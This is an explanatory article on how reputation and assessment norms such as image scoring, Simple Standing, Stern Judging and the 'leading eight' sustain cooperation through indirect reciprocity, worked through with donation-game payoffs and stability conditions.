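# How reputation and the spread of information sustain cooperation among self-interested agents

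## Why defectors gain and how reputation can change that

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which a person who helps somebody later gets help from someone else, who saw or heard about the first act and helps because of it. Biologists and economists study it as a possible explanation for why people give blood, directions and money to strangers who will never be in a position to return the favor. This behavior is puzzling because helpers give something up, and both natural selection and self-interest favor those who don't.

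The proposed answer depends on people knowing who has helped in the past. They can then choose to help those who helped others, which makes a reputation for helping worth the effort of earning it. If people know too little, disagree about someone's reputation, or believe false reports, their help goes to the wrong people and cooperation may fail.

### The donation game

Most of the theory uses one small game. One player, the donor, can give up an amount c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. A donor who helps is cooperating. A donor who doesn't help is defecting, and both players get nothing. In the examples below, b is 5 and c is 1.

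The recipient has no move, by design. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), theorists like the game because it removes direct reciprocity, in which the same two people return each other's favours. This leaves only the donor's choice and the opinion a bystander forms of it.

A donor who plays once and thinks no further should defect, since 0 is better than −1. Nothing changes if everyone takes both roles. Suppose two people meet and each can help the other. Their payoffs then form a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation:

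| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting earns one unit more.

The same arithmetic applies to a population in which strangers meet at random and know nothing about one another. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the average payoffs for a population of N individuals, i of whom are cooperators. A cooperator earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c, and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). Suppose 51 of 101 people are cooperators. Each cooperator has 50 other cooperators among 100 possible partners and earns 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Each defector has 51 and earns 2.55. The defector's lead is always c + b/(N − 1), which here is 1.05. The second term exists only because cooperators cannot receive their own help, and in a large population it approaches zero, leaving a lead of about c.

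A larger benefit is not enough to sustain cooperation. Raising b from 5 to 500 makes a random encounter worth far more to defectors and cooperators alike, but defectors still avoid the cost. When b is 5, a population of cooperators earns 4 per head, compared with 0 in a population of defectors. But a lone defector among 100 cooperators gets 5 while the others get 3.95 each, so full cooperation is not stable.

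### What selection does with the difference

Payoffs matter here because they change who is around later. In a biological reading, payoff is fitness: individuals who earn more leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the strategy. In a cultural reading, payoff is success in being imitated, as when people look around, notice who is doing well and copy them. The cultural process can run in weeks where the genetic one needs generations, but Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, note that both can take the same mathematical form, the replicator equation. If x is the share of cooperators, u their average payoff and v the average payoff of defectors, the equation reads

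dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u − v).

A strategy spreads when it earns more than the alternative, and it spreads fastest when both are common. In a large population with random, anonymous encounters, cooperators earn c less than defectors (u − v = −c), so the share of cooperators falls whatever its starting point. With c = 1, it falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 9.2 units of time, and the average payoff falls from 3.96 to 0.04. The unit of time depends on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction or imitation.

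Selection can make everyone worse off in the donation game because the fitness of each type depends on how many cooperators there are. Nowak points out that Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in genetics by which average fitness rises under selection, holds when selection is constant, so it does not apply here.

Theorists usually ask whether a strategy would survive once nearly everybody used it, which is a narrower question than where the population ends up. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it earns more than any rare alternative. Defection is stable against cooperation because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 while the defectors earn 0. Unconditional cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperators earn 4. If a rare alternative earns exactly as much as the common strategy, selection does not remove it, and its share can rise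 or fall by chance.

Evolutionary stability means only that a strategy, once common, resists invasion by rare alternatives. Two quite different strategies can both be stable in the same game, and stability does not explain how either became common. A stable form of cooperation may therefore exist but be hard to reach from a population of defectors.

### Help has to reach helpers

The whole argument for defection depends on one assumption, that cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive help. Drop it. Let h be the chance that a cooperator gets help in an encounter and k the chance that a defector does. Cooperators earn bh − c, defectors earn bk, and cooperators do better when

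h − k > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator does better than a defector only if its chance of getting help is more than 20 percentage points higher. The cause of the gap doesn't change this threshold, and nobody has to intend it. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) states the requirement as a correlation between giving and receiving. The main explanations of cooperation differ in where this correlation comes from.

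Kin selection directs help towards other helpers through shared genes. Someone who carries a gene for helping relatives is likely to have relatives who carry it too, so the help falls disproportionately on other carriers. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours such help if r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of donor and recipient, c is the donor's loss of fitness and b is the recipient's gain. Full siblings have r = 1/2 and cousins 1/8, so at c/b = 0.2 selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin. *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper that combines kin selection with reciprocity, gives the example of sterile worker ants, which pass on shared genes by helping the queen. Kinship also predicts who helps whom among people, but *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* recounts that networks of help extend well beyond the family.

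Direct reciprocity creates the correlation because people remember their own dealings and help those who have helped them. Let w be the probability that the same two individuals meet again after each encounter. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, each earn 4 per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is the better choice when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or w > c/b. The cooperator earns an average of 8 when w is 0.5 but only 4.44 when w is 0.1, while the defector earns 5 in both cases.

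Neither mechanism can explain help between unrelated people who will not meet again. In that case r and w are both zero, so neither exceeds c/b, however small c is. Nowak adds that direct reciprocity also requires both parties to be able to help, while many human encounters are brief and only one person is in a position to help the other.

A large group does not necessarily rule out direct reciprocity. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on simple networks and found that direct reciprocity came to dominate indirect strategies in larger populations too, as long as players had unlimited memory. When memory was flawed or direct reciprocity was absent, indirect strategies could take over. People who deal with the same partners repeatedly and remember what happened therefore have less need of reputations.

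Two more mechanisms on Nowak's list depend on clustering. Cooperators who live next to one another, or in the same group, receive a disproportionate share of one another's help, and groups with many cooperators may outgrow the rest. Indirect reciprocity can work without clustering, in a single population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, as long as people know something about how those they meet have behaved in the past.

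### Early accounts of indirect reciprocity

*The basis of morality* (Sigmund, 2015) traces the idea that other people's opinions sustain good conduct to Darwin, who wrote in *The Descent of Man* that praise and blame largely influence the human motive to give aid. Modern work begins with the biologist Robert Trivers, whose *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) showed how selection can work against a cheater who takes help and does not return it. He applied the model to cleaner fish, birds' warning calls and humans. His theory mainly concerned direct reciprocity, but it made repayment a respectable explanation for help between non-relatives. Sigmund reports that it also strongly influenced Richard Alexander, the biologist who did most to develop the theory of indirect reciprocity.

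Alexander's best-known statement of indirect reciprocity is the 1987 book *The Biology of Moral Systems*. A forerunner, *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems* (Alexander, 1985), defines indirect reciprocity as the case where the return on a social investment is likely to come from someone other than the individual who received the help. Alexander describes it as what happens when direct reciprocity takes place before "an interested audience". A helps B, and B helps A in return. C, who has been watching, then helps B, expecting B to return the help. If B had not repaid A, C would have avoided B.

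In this scheme, C watches how others behave to decide whom to deal with, and the payoff still comes from ordinary repayment between two people. Sigmund mentions one such strategy, Observer Tit For Tat, which Pollock and Dugatkin studied in 1992. It behaves like tit-for-tat except in the first round, when it refuses anyone who refused a third party in their last encounter. Later theorists removed the need for direct repayment. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), A helps B, C sees this and helps A, D sees that and helps C, and nobody needs to meet the same person twice.

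Alexander also saw that being observed gives people a reason to fake generosity. In one of the 1985 schemes, a cheat only appears to help, and an observer is fooled into helping the cheat. Observers then get better at spotting the deception, and more skilled cheats follow. Alexander expected a long contest between the skill of seeming generous and the skill of seeing through it. Most of the mathematical models that followed leave out this kind of deception. Observers in these models can make mistakes, but the mistakes happen at random, and no one causes them for their own benefit.

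Alexander thought of morality as cohesion within groups that compete, sometimes violently, with other groups, and he counted the success of one's own group among the returns on helping. Models of indirect reciprocity usually have only one population and no rival groups. Sigmund notes that they support Alexander's claim that moral conduct need not involve self-sacrifice, though in a different setting from his. He also calls such models artificial devices, useful for thought experiments and far from reality. That seems fair, since such models can be used to show that reputation is enough to sustain cooperation under stated conditions, but not that it did so in human history.

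The economist Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare* described a game of mutual aid in which people keep or lose good standing according to how they treat others. Biologists took up the idea more than a decade later.

In 1989 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether indirect reciprocity could work without reputations. They analysed rings in which A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. Each member needs to know only whether the member before them has helped. Sigmund reports that they found such rings break easily because help takes such a roundabout path back to the giver.

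Without reputations, cooperation in a ring of people quickly becomes harder to sustain as the ring grows. Suppose each of n people helps the next only while still receiving help, and let w be the chance that the ring lasts another round. Someone who stops helping saves c in every round from then on. The refusal travels one link per round, so they keep receiving help worth b for n − 1 rounds. Helping is therefore the better choice only if w^(n − 1) > c/b, which for two people is the condition for direct reciprocity. If b is five times c, w must exceed 0.2 with two people, 0.45 with three, 0.84 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. One accidental failure to help also starts a chain of refusals that eventually reaches the person who failed. Boyd and Richerson concluded that indirect reciprocity was likely to matter only in small, close groups. That looks right for chains without reputations, but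 it does not carry over to a population in which third parties can learn directly what someone did, because the penalty no longer has to travel all the way round.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori used the theory of repeated games, which studies what behavior far-sighted, self-interested players can sustain as an equilibrium. He considered agents who change partners over time, so that a cheated person may never get the chance to retaliate and others have to do it instead. One of the paper's two main results is that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only their own experience.

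Under contagion, as Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe it, a player who meets a defection defects against all future opponents, and these defections spread the news that somebody has cheated. The number of defectors can at most double in each round, so in a community of a hundred the news needs at least seven rounds to reach everyone. The punishment falls on the innocent as well as the guilty, and a single mistaken defection can end cooperation throughout the community.

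Kandori's other result requires more information but is much stronger. If each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the labels change systematically with conduct, the community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Labels let people refuse cooperation only to those who deserve refusal. But the theorem assumes orderly labels and leaves open who updates them when there is no central registrar, by what rule, and what happens if two people read the same label differently.

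### Three strategies and three kinds of error

Most later work starts from three strategies. An unconditional cooperator always helps, a defector never helps, and a discriminator helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. In the simplest version, a reputation is either good or bad.

Suppose everyone's reputation is common knowledge, and that defectors have a bad reputation and everyone else has a good one. Defectors then get help only from unconditional cooperators, while unconditional cooperators also get it from discriminators. The difference in help received is the share of discriminators in the population, so by the condition derived above, unconditional cooperators do better than defectors when that share exceeds c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is a fifth of the population. Discriminators do better still, because they don't lose c by helping defectors,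 as long as refusing a defector doesn't damage their own reputation. Whether it does depends on how observers judge refusals, which is the subject of much of the theory.

When discriminators make up less than one fifth of the population, defectors win. Cooperation is therefore hard to start, because a few discriminators among many defectors find almost nobody worth helping and almost nobody who will help them. If there are no defectors left and nobody errs, discriminators and unconditional cooperators behave identically and both earn 4. The share of discriminators can then shrink by chance, and if it falls below one fifth, defectors can return.

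Donors rarely know every recipient's reputation. If q is the probability of knowing it, Nowak's rule is that indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation only when q > c/b. If discriminators give unknown recipients the benefit of the doubt, a lone defector among them gets help from every donor who doesn't know its reputation. At q = 0.5 the defector earns 2.5 and the discriminators 4, but at q = 0.1 the defector earns 4.5, more than the discriminators. The rules for kin selection and direct reciprocity have the same form, with relatedness or the probability of meeting again in place of q. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes direct reciprocity, which relies on each individual's memory, from indirect reciprocity, which relies on the group's collective memory.

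Collective memory can be wrong, and the models distinguish three kinds of error. In an error of action, the donor means to help but fails, as when a parcel gets lost in the post. In an error of perception, the donor helps but an observer mistakes it for a refusal. In an error of assessment, an observer sees the act correctly but assigns the donor the wrong reputation. Errors of perception and assessment can affect some observers and not others, so they can leave two people with opposite opinions of the same donor. An error of action does not cause such disagreement by itself, because every observer sees the same refusal.

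Errors ensure that some people always have bad reputations, even in a population without defectors, so discriminators and unconditional cooperators no longer behave alike or earn the same payoff. Which of them does better depends on what happens after the first error. Suppose A tries to help B but fails. C, a discriminator, mistakes this for a refusal and later refuses to help A. D sees C refuse. If D counts that against C, two well-meaning people have already lost their good reputations because of one error.

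## Image scoring as a record of past actions

Whether D should think worse of C depends on the assessment rule, the part of a social norm that observers use to turn an action into a reputation. Image scoring, the simplest such rule, counts helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient is. D therefore thinks worse of C, even though C only refused someone who looked like a defector. The rule is attractive because a reputation is just a record of what someone has done as a donor, so D doesn't need to know anything about A.

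Nowak and Sigmund proposed image scoring in 1998 in the simulation study already mentioned and a companion paper, *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, which solves simpler versions of the model algebraically.

### Scores in a simulated population

In the simulations, every player starts with a score of 0. Helping raises the donor's score by one and refusing lowers it by one, within limits of −5 and +5, while the recipient's score stays the same. A strategy is a number k, and a player helps only recipients whose score is at least k. A player with k = −5 therefore helps everyone, while one with k = +6 helps no one because no score goes that high. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

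The basic run had 100 players, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1. In each generation the program drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, so a player had 2.5 encounters on average and rarely met the same partner twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited k but not the score. The run began with a random mix of strategies. After 20 generations k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated, after 150 almost all players used k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out.

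Nowak and Sigmund found that about two encounters per lifetime could sustain cooperation. This is surprising because most defectors in such a population escape punishment. A player with only two encounters can suffer for refusing to help only if they are the donor in the first and the recipient in the second, which happens a quarter of the time. Part of the reason cooperation survives must be that donors give up little compared with what recipients gain. With b ten times c, helping leaves the donor better off if it raises their chance of getting help later by more than ten percentage points.

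In this version, every player knows every other player's score. In a more demanding version, only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers see each encounter, and everyone else's opinion of the donor stays the same. Each player acted as donor about ten times per generation. Over ten million generations, strategies with k of 0 or less made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100, where a player would see roughly one of another player's ten decisions.

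### How much donors must know

The simpler models have two reputations, good and bad, which depend only on what a player did when last a donor. They lead to the condition already given, q > c/b, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. It follows from comparing two payoffs in a population of discriminators who never err and who help recipients they know nothing about. Each resident gives and receives help once per round and earns b − c, while a lone defector earns (1 − q)b. The residents do better if

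b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, donors must know the reputation of more than one recipient in five.

Helping a stranger lowers a discriminator's payoff by c but earns it a good reputation, which raises its payoff by b whenever the next donor is a discriminator. Nowak and Sigmund showed that selection favours helping strangers once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, even though defectors get their only payoff from this help. They compare the first gift to a club's entrance fee.

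Players must also live long enough for a bad reputation to matter. In the model with incomplete information, each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in a round, and a defector has a good reputation until its first turn as donor. Discriminators can resist defectors only if the average number of rounds exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, this threshold is 1.5 rounds if donors know every reputation (q = 1), 2.3 if they know half (q = 0.5), and 9 if they know a quarter (q = 0.25).

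These conditions concern a population in which discriminators are already common. When they are rare, they face a barrier. Let x be the share of discriminators and let everyone else be a defector. Suppose for the moment that reputation reveals a person's type, so that discriminators always have a good reputation and defectors a bad one. A discriminator gets help from every other discriminator, which is worth bx. She gives help to discriminators and to the defectors she doesn't recognize, which costs c(1 − q + qx). A defector gets b(1 − q)x. The discriminator does better when

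x > c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)).

For b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, discriminators must therefore make up more than 25 per cent of the population before they start to spread. The barrier is 58 per cent at q = 0.3 and 3 per cent at q = 0.9. It reaches 100 per cent at q = 0.2, which is c/b, so at that point even a population made up almost entirely of discriminators can't keep defectors out. (The threshold of one fifth in the previous section is the share of discriminators that unconditional cooperators need in order to beat defectors.)

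Assuming that reputation reveals type barely affects the condition q > c/b, because few discriminators in a large population ever have to refuse a single defector. The assumption matters a great deal at the barrier, where most of the population may be defectors and discriminators often refuse them, because under image scoring each refusal gives the discriminator a bad reputation too.

The size of the effect shows up in Nowak and Sigmund's model with a fixed number of rounds N, in which everybody is both donor and recipient in every round. Discriminators help everyone in the first round and know all reputations afterwards. The barrier is the value of x that solves x + x² + … + x^(N−1) = c/(b − c). If refusing defectors left a discriminator's reputation intact, it would be c/((N − 1)(b − c)). For b = 5 and c = 1 the two compare as follows:

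| Rounds per lifetime | Barrier if reputation reveals type | Barrier under image scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 20.0% |

With two rounds, the barrier is the same whether or not refusing a defector damages a discriminator's reputation, because nobody refuses anyone until the last round, when a bad reputation no longer has consequences. With more rounds, discriminators who could refuse defectors without damaging their own reputations would need only a small initial share of the population. Under image scoring, the barrier never falls below c/b, however many rounds people play.

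### How unconditional cooperators let defectors back in

When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to the simulation, giving each offspring a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting a random strategy, cooperation and defection alternated in endless cycles. Populations with k = 0 or −1 cooperated for long stretches. Then strategies such as k = −4 or −5, which help nearly everyone, became common by chance. Defectors with k = 4 or 5 spread by exploiting them, average payoffs collapsed, and strict discriminators eventually displaced the defectors. Cooperation lasted much longer in runs without unconditional cooperators.

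Unconditional cooperators can become common by chance when there are no defectors and no errors. The danger to the population depends on how common they are when the next defector appears.

In an example where each agent lives for two rounds, a share z of the population are discriminators and the rest are unconditional cooperators. Each act of help gives the recipient b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the helper, so everyone earns 4 per round, or 8 in a lifetime. A rare defector gets 5 in the first round, when nobody knows it yet, and 5(1 − z) in the second, when only unconditional cooperators still help it. It earns more than the others in total when z is below 40 per cent.

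Defectors who arrive when z is above 40 per cent therefore disappear at once. If z is below 25 per cent, they take over. Between the two values they gain at first, mostly by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, who become scarcer. Discriminators then make up a larger share of those who are left, so the defectors have fewer victims and die out, leaving a population with more discriminators than before the invasion.

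Nowak and Sigmund drew the odd conclusion from this that defectors succeed only if they appear rarely. Frequent failed invasions keep removing unconditional cooperators, while long periods without invasions allow z to drift from above 40 per cent to below 25 per cent. This conclusion depends on lives having a fixed length. If there is instead a constant chance w of another round, the intermediate zone disappears, and defectors win whenever discriminators make up less than c/(wb) of the population and lose whenever they make up more. In both versions, when discriminators succeed, they remove the defectors whose presence made discrimination worthwhile.

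### Why refusing a defector does not pay

Chance can work against discriminators, but the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised a more basic objection in *Evolution of Cooperation through Indirect Reciprocity* (2001). They argued that a self-interested player in this game would have no reason to discriminate.

Their argument starts from the fact that a donor will not meet the recipient again, so the recipient can neither return the favour nor take revenge. The decision can affect the donor's future only through the donor's own score. Under image scoring, that score rises after any gift and falls after any refusal, whoever the recipient was. Helping a defector therefore has the same cost, c, as helping a cooperator and earns the same credit. The donor should help both if the credit is worth more than c and neither if it is worth less. So a sensible player would watch their own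 score, and want to know how others react to it, but ignore the recipient's score.

This creates a paradox, because cooperation depends on at least some donors considering the recipient's score. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, when players could consider both the recipient's score and their own, the most common strategy under full information was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while the donor's own score was below 1. Players with this strategy stopped helping once their reputation was good enough. When players could consider only their own score, they helped in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, because a good score brings no reward if nobody looks at recipients' scores.

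The two authors had also noted that a discriminator who punishes a low scorer by refusing to help lowers her own score. When errors occur, this happens even in a population without defectors. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, concluded that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once there are errors, whereas a rule that excuses justified refusals can.

Brandt and Sigmund (2005) explain why with a short derivation in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*. Let r be the chance that an intended gift succeeds, g the share of people with a good reputation, and z the share of discriminators. After the first round, an unconditional cooperator earns r(brqz − c) more per round than a defector. A discriminator's advantage over a defector is that amount multiplied by 1 − q + qg, the fraction of encounters in which she tries to help. Every gift yields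 the same net return, whoever receives it, and discriminators make fewer gifts than unconditional cooperators.

Discriminators therefore never earn more than both other strategies. If giving brings a net gain, unconditional cooperators earn the most, and if it brings a net loss, defectors do. With b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.5 and one gift in twenty failing, each member of a population of discriminators earns 1.24 more per round than a lone defector would. Defectors can't invade, but a lone unconditional cooperator would earn 1.31 more than the defector, so unconditional cooperators can spread. Selection then reduces the share of discriminators, which previously fell only by chance, until it reaches c/(brq), here 42 per cent, where all three strategies earn the same. Any small random dip below that point lets defectors take over.

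Leimar and Hammerstein also simulated many separate groups with some migration between them. Selection eliminated image scoring unless helpers gave up very little or chance played a very large part in which strategies spread. In the 1998 simulations, helpers gave up little, and players formed a single isolated population of no more than 100, in which chance matters a good deal. Those simulations are therefore weak evidence that image scoring would persist in larger or better connected populations.

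### Replies to the objection

One defence of image scoring is that discriminators need not resist every rival by themselves. They could instead form a stable mixture with unconditional cooperators, as long as the mixture keeps defectors out. The mixture fails in the way just described when there is a constant chance of another round and players make some errors. But according to Brandt and Sigmund, Michael Fishman found in 2003 that it can repel defectors if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds.

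The length of the game matters because a donor who refuses to help in the last round saves c and has no later rounds in which a bad reputation could do harm. If all players start together with good reputations, discriminators have nobody to refuse in the first round, and they refuse more often as errors accumulate. Many of their refusals therefore come near the end, when a bad reputation does little damage. This gives discriminators an advantage that they lack when any round is equally likely to be the last.

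Brandt and Sigmund doubted that this would help outside a laboratory, where people don't all begin and end their dealings at the same time. They modelled a population that players join one at a time. In this model, discriminators meet people with bad reputations as often early in life as late, and defectors can again invade, whether the number of rounds is fixed, random or infinite. This is still true if discriminators refuse to help strangers instead of trusting them, or if they help recipients with bad reputations whenever their own reputation needs repair.

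They offered a different solution, based on a model by Mojdeh Mohtashemi and Lik Mui in which people who receive help also gain the donor's acquaintances. Their solution requires only that people learn more about others as they age. Older discriminators then recognize more of the people they want to refuse, and so refuse more often. Suppose everyone lives for ten rounds and knows a tenth of all reputations in the first round, two tenths in the second, and so on up to all of them in the tenth. With the same benefit, cost and error rate as before, the mixture settles at about 47 per cent discriminators, and defectors can invade only if that share falls below about 43 per cent. The margin is narrow, but selection now restores the mixture after a small disturbance. A population of defectors is also stable, so the solution explains how cooperation might last but not how it began.

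Brandt and Sigmund state that the mixture is safe if players are sufficiently likely to have more than one round. Their payoffs imply a stricter condition, that players in their last round must know more reputations than the average player does. The condition holds in the example, where everyone lives equally long and players know the most reputations in their last round. It fails if the chance of another round is the same at every age, because players about to leave are then no older, on average, than the rest. Defectors then again earn as much as the other two strategies at the point where the mixture settles, however fast players learn one another's reputations. Growing acquaintance therefore works for much the same reason as a fixed number of rounds, because it moves refusals to later rounds, when a player loses little by refusing. Brandt and Sigmund note that it also implies people should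 become less generous with age.

Neither reply fully answers Leimar and Hammerstein's argument, because both consider only three strategies. A player could do better by ignoring the recipient and acting on their own age, helping everyone when they expected many more rounds and refusing everyone when they knew the last round had come. The mixture is stable only if no player can do this.

Brandt and Sigmund also note that people in experiments often pay to punish others, so the disadvantage of refusing a defector may not deter them. This may well describe how people behave, but it doesn't explain how a willingness to accept that disadvantage could have evolved, which was the original question.

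Most theorists have instead changed the assessment rule so that refusing a bad recipient does not count against the donor. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, treat it as established that image scoring fails under errors, but describe the laboratory evidence as mixed on whether people judge by more than the donor's action. To judge a refusal under the more lenient rule, observers also need to know the reputation of the person refused, which depends in turn on whom that person had helped or refused before. Nowak and Sigmund thought that such a rule was probably closer to how human communities work. They kept the simpler image scoring rule partly because, under the lenient rule, an observer who is wrong about a recipient will also misjudge the donor, and the mistake can spread.

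## Standing, social norms and the context of an action

Under the more lenient rule, C could refuse A and keep a good reputation, because A appeared to have refused B. Theorists call such a refusal justified defection. Sugden's game of mutual aid already allowed it, because people lost their good standing only by refusing someone in good standing. According to *A tale of two defectors*, strategies based on standing need information about intent as well as action. In most models, the recipient's reputation provides information about the donor's intent, because a donor who refuses a known defector probably isn't doing so just to save their own resources.

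### What an observer has to know

Theorists classify assessment rules by the information they use. A first-order rule uses only the donor's action. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's reputation before the action. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, extended this to fourth-order rules, which also use the recipient's previous reputation. With two possible actions and two possible reputations, there are 4 first-order rules, 16 second-order rules, 256 third-order rules and 65,536 fourth-order rules. Each count includes the simpler rules that ignore some of the information.

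A social norm combines an assessment rule with an action rule, which donors use to decide whom to help. The usual action rule is the discriminator's.

Suppose that helping a good recipient makes the donor good and refusing one makes the donor bad. A second-order rule then has to settle only how to judge donors who meet bad recipients, and there are four ways to do it:

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
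|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

If C refuses to help A, who has a bad reputation, C becomes bad under image scoring and Shunning but is good under Simple Standing and Stern Judging. If C helps A, C is good under image scoring and Simple Standing but bad under Shunning and Stern Judging. Under Shunning, C therefore gets a bad reputation from meeting A, whether or not C helps.

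### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, analysed the results of an exhaustive search that they had published two years earlier. They had gone through all 256 third-order assessment rules, each of which donors can combine with any of 16 action rules. They wanted to know which rules could keep cooperation both high and evolutionarily stable when donors sometimes fail to give the help they intended and observers sometimes report the wrong thing. Only eight could. (Swapping the words "good" and "bad" throughout gives eight mirror images that work identically.)

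The leading eight share four principles:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good, which maintains cooperation.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, which identifies defectors.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, which is justified defection.
- A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again, so people can apologize and be forgiven.

These principles fix five of the eight judgements that a third-order rule has to make. The other three can go either way, which is why there are eight norms:

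| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | good | good | bad |
| Consistent Standing | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good | good |
| Unnamed (L4) | good | bad | good |
| Unnamed (L5) | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | bad | good |
| Staying | good | bad | bad |
| Judging | bad | bad | bad |

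Of the eight norms, only Simple Standing and Stern Judging are second-order. Under the other six, the verdict sometimes depends on the donor's earlier reputation. Image scoring and Shunning are not among the eight because they break the third principle. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, trace two of the eight to earlier work in economics. Standing is Sugden's norm, and Stern Judging simplifies one that Kandori proposed.

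### What a good reputation is worth

An exhaustive search can identify which norms work, but it doesn't explain why they work. It also can't cover rules that assign reputations with some probability, because there are infinitely many. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derived a stability condition that covers all third-order norms, including probabilistic ones, at any error rate. They assumed a very large population, public assessment (everyone holds the same opinion of each person), and enough encounters for the share of good reputations to settle.

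Their central quantity is Δv, the extra payoff that a person with a good reputation can expect over the whole future, compared with the same person with a bad one. It is finite because the effect of today's reputation wears off. A donor who helps gives up c now and may improve their chance of a good reputation. Helping is the best choice when

(chance of a good reputation after helping − chance after refusing) × Δv > c.

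By the theorem, a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if this inequality holds wherever the action rule prescribes help and the opposite strict inequality holds wherever it prescribes refusal. The donor and recipient can each be good or bad, so there are four situations to check. Rare deviators can differ only in their action rule, since one person's private standards don't change what the whole population thinks.

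For discriminators under a second-order rule, a good reputation is worth b more than a bad one (Δv = b). In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient. A recipient gets b if good and nothing if bad, and keeps the same reputation. A donor's new reputation depends on the action and the recipient's reputation, not on the donor's old one. A reputation therefore lasts until the player's next turn as donor, and on average the player is a recipient once before then.

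This makes it easy to compare the four rules. Let μ be the chance that the population assigns the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes, and let it be 0.02. A donor who helps a good recipient then has a good reputation with probability 0.98, compared with 0.02 for one who refuses. With b = 5 and c = 1, the difference is worth 0.96 × 5 = 4.8, so helping leaves the donor 3.8 better off. This holds for all four rules, which differ only in how they treat an encounter with a bad recipient:

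| Assessment rule | Donor's gain from helping a good recipient | Donor's gain from helping a bad recipient | Are discriminators stable? | Share of people who are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 3.8 | 3.8 | no | 50% |
| Simple Standing | 3.8 | −1 | yes | 98% |
| Stern Judging | 3.8 | −5.8 | yes | 98% |
| Shunning | 3.8 | −1 | yes | 50% |

Image scoring fails because, as Leimar and Hammerstein argued, helping a bad recipient is as profitable as helping a good one. The theorem shows that no choice of b and c changes this.

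Under Shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation either way and might as well save c. Discriminators are therefore stable, but bad reputations spread. A person who becomes bad by mistake can recover by helping a good recipient at their next turn as donor. Before then, they are a recipient once on average, and whoever meets them becomes bad. Each bad reputation produces about one more before it disappears, while errors keep adding new ones. The population settles at half good and half bad however small μ is, and a smaller μ only slows the decline. With μ = 0.02 and everybody good at the start, about 83 per cent are still good after ten turns each as donor, and about 57 per cent after fifty. If 2 per cent of intended help also fails, the share with good reputations eventually falls to about a third.

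Simple Standing and Stern Judging avoid both problems because refusing to help a bad recipient leaves the donor with a good reputation. The donor then has no reason to help, and the recipient's bad reputation doesn't spread to the donor.

### How much error the norms tolerate

Other errors raise the benefit that cooperation needs. Let ε be the chance that a refusal passes for help and e the chance that intended help fails. Under Stern Judging, discriminators are stable if and only if

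b/c > 1/((1 − ε)(1 − e)(1 − 2μ)).

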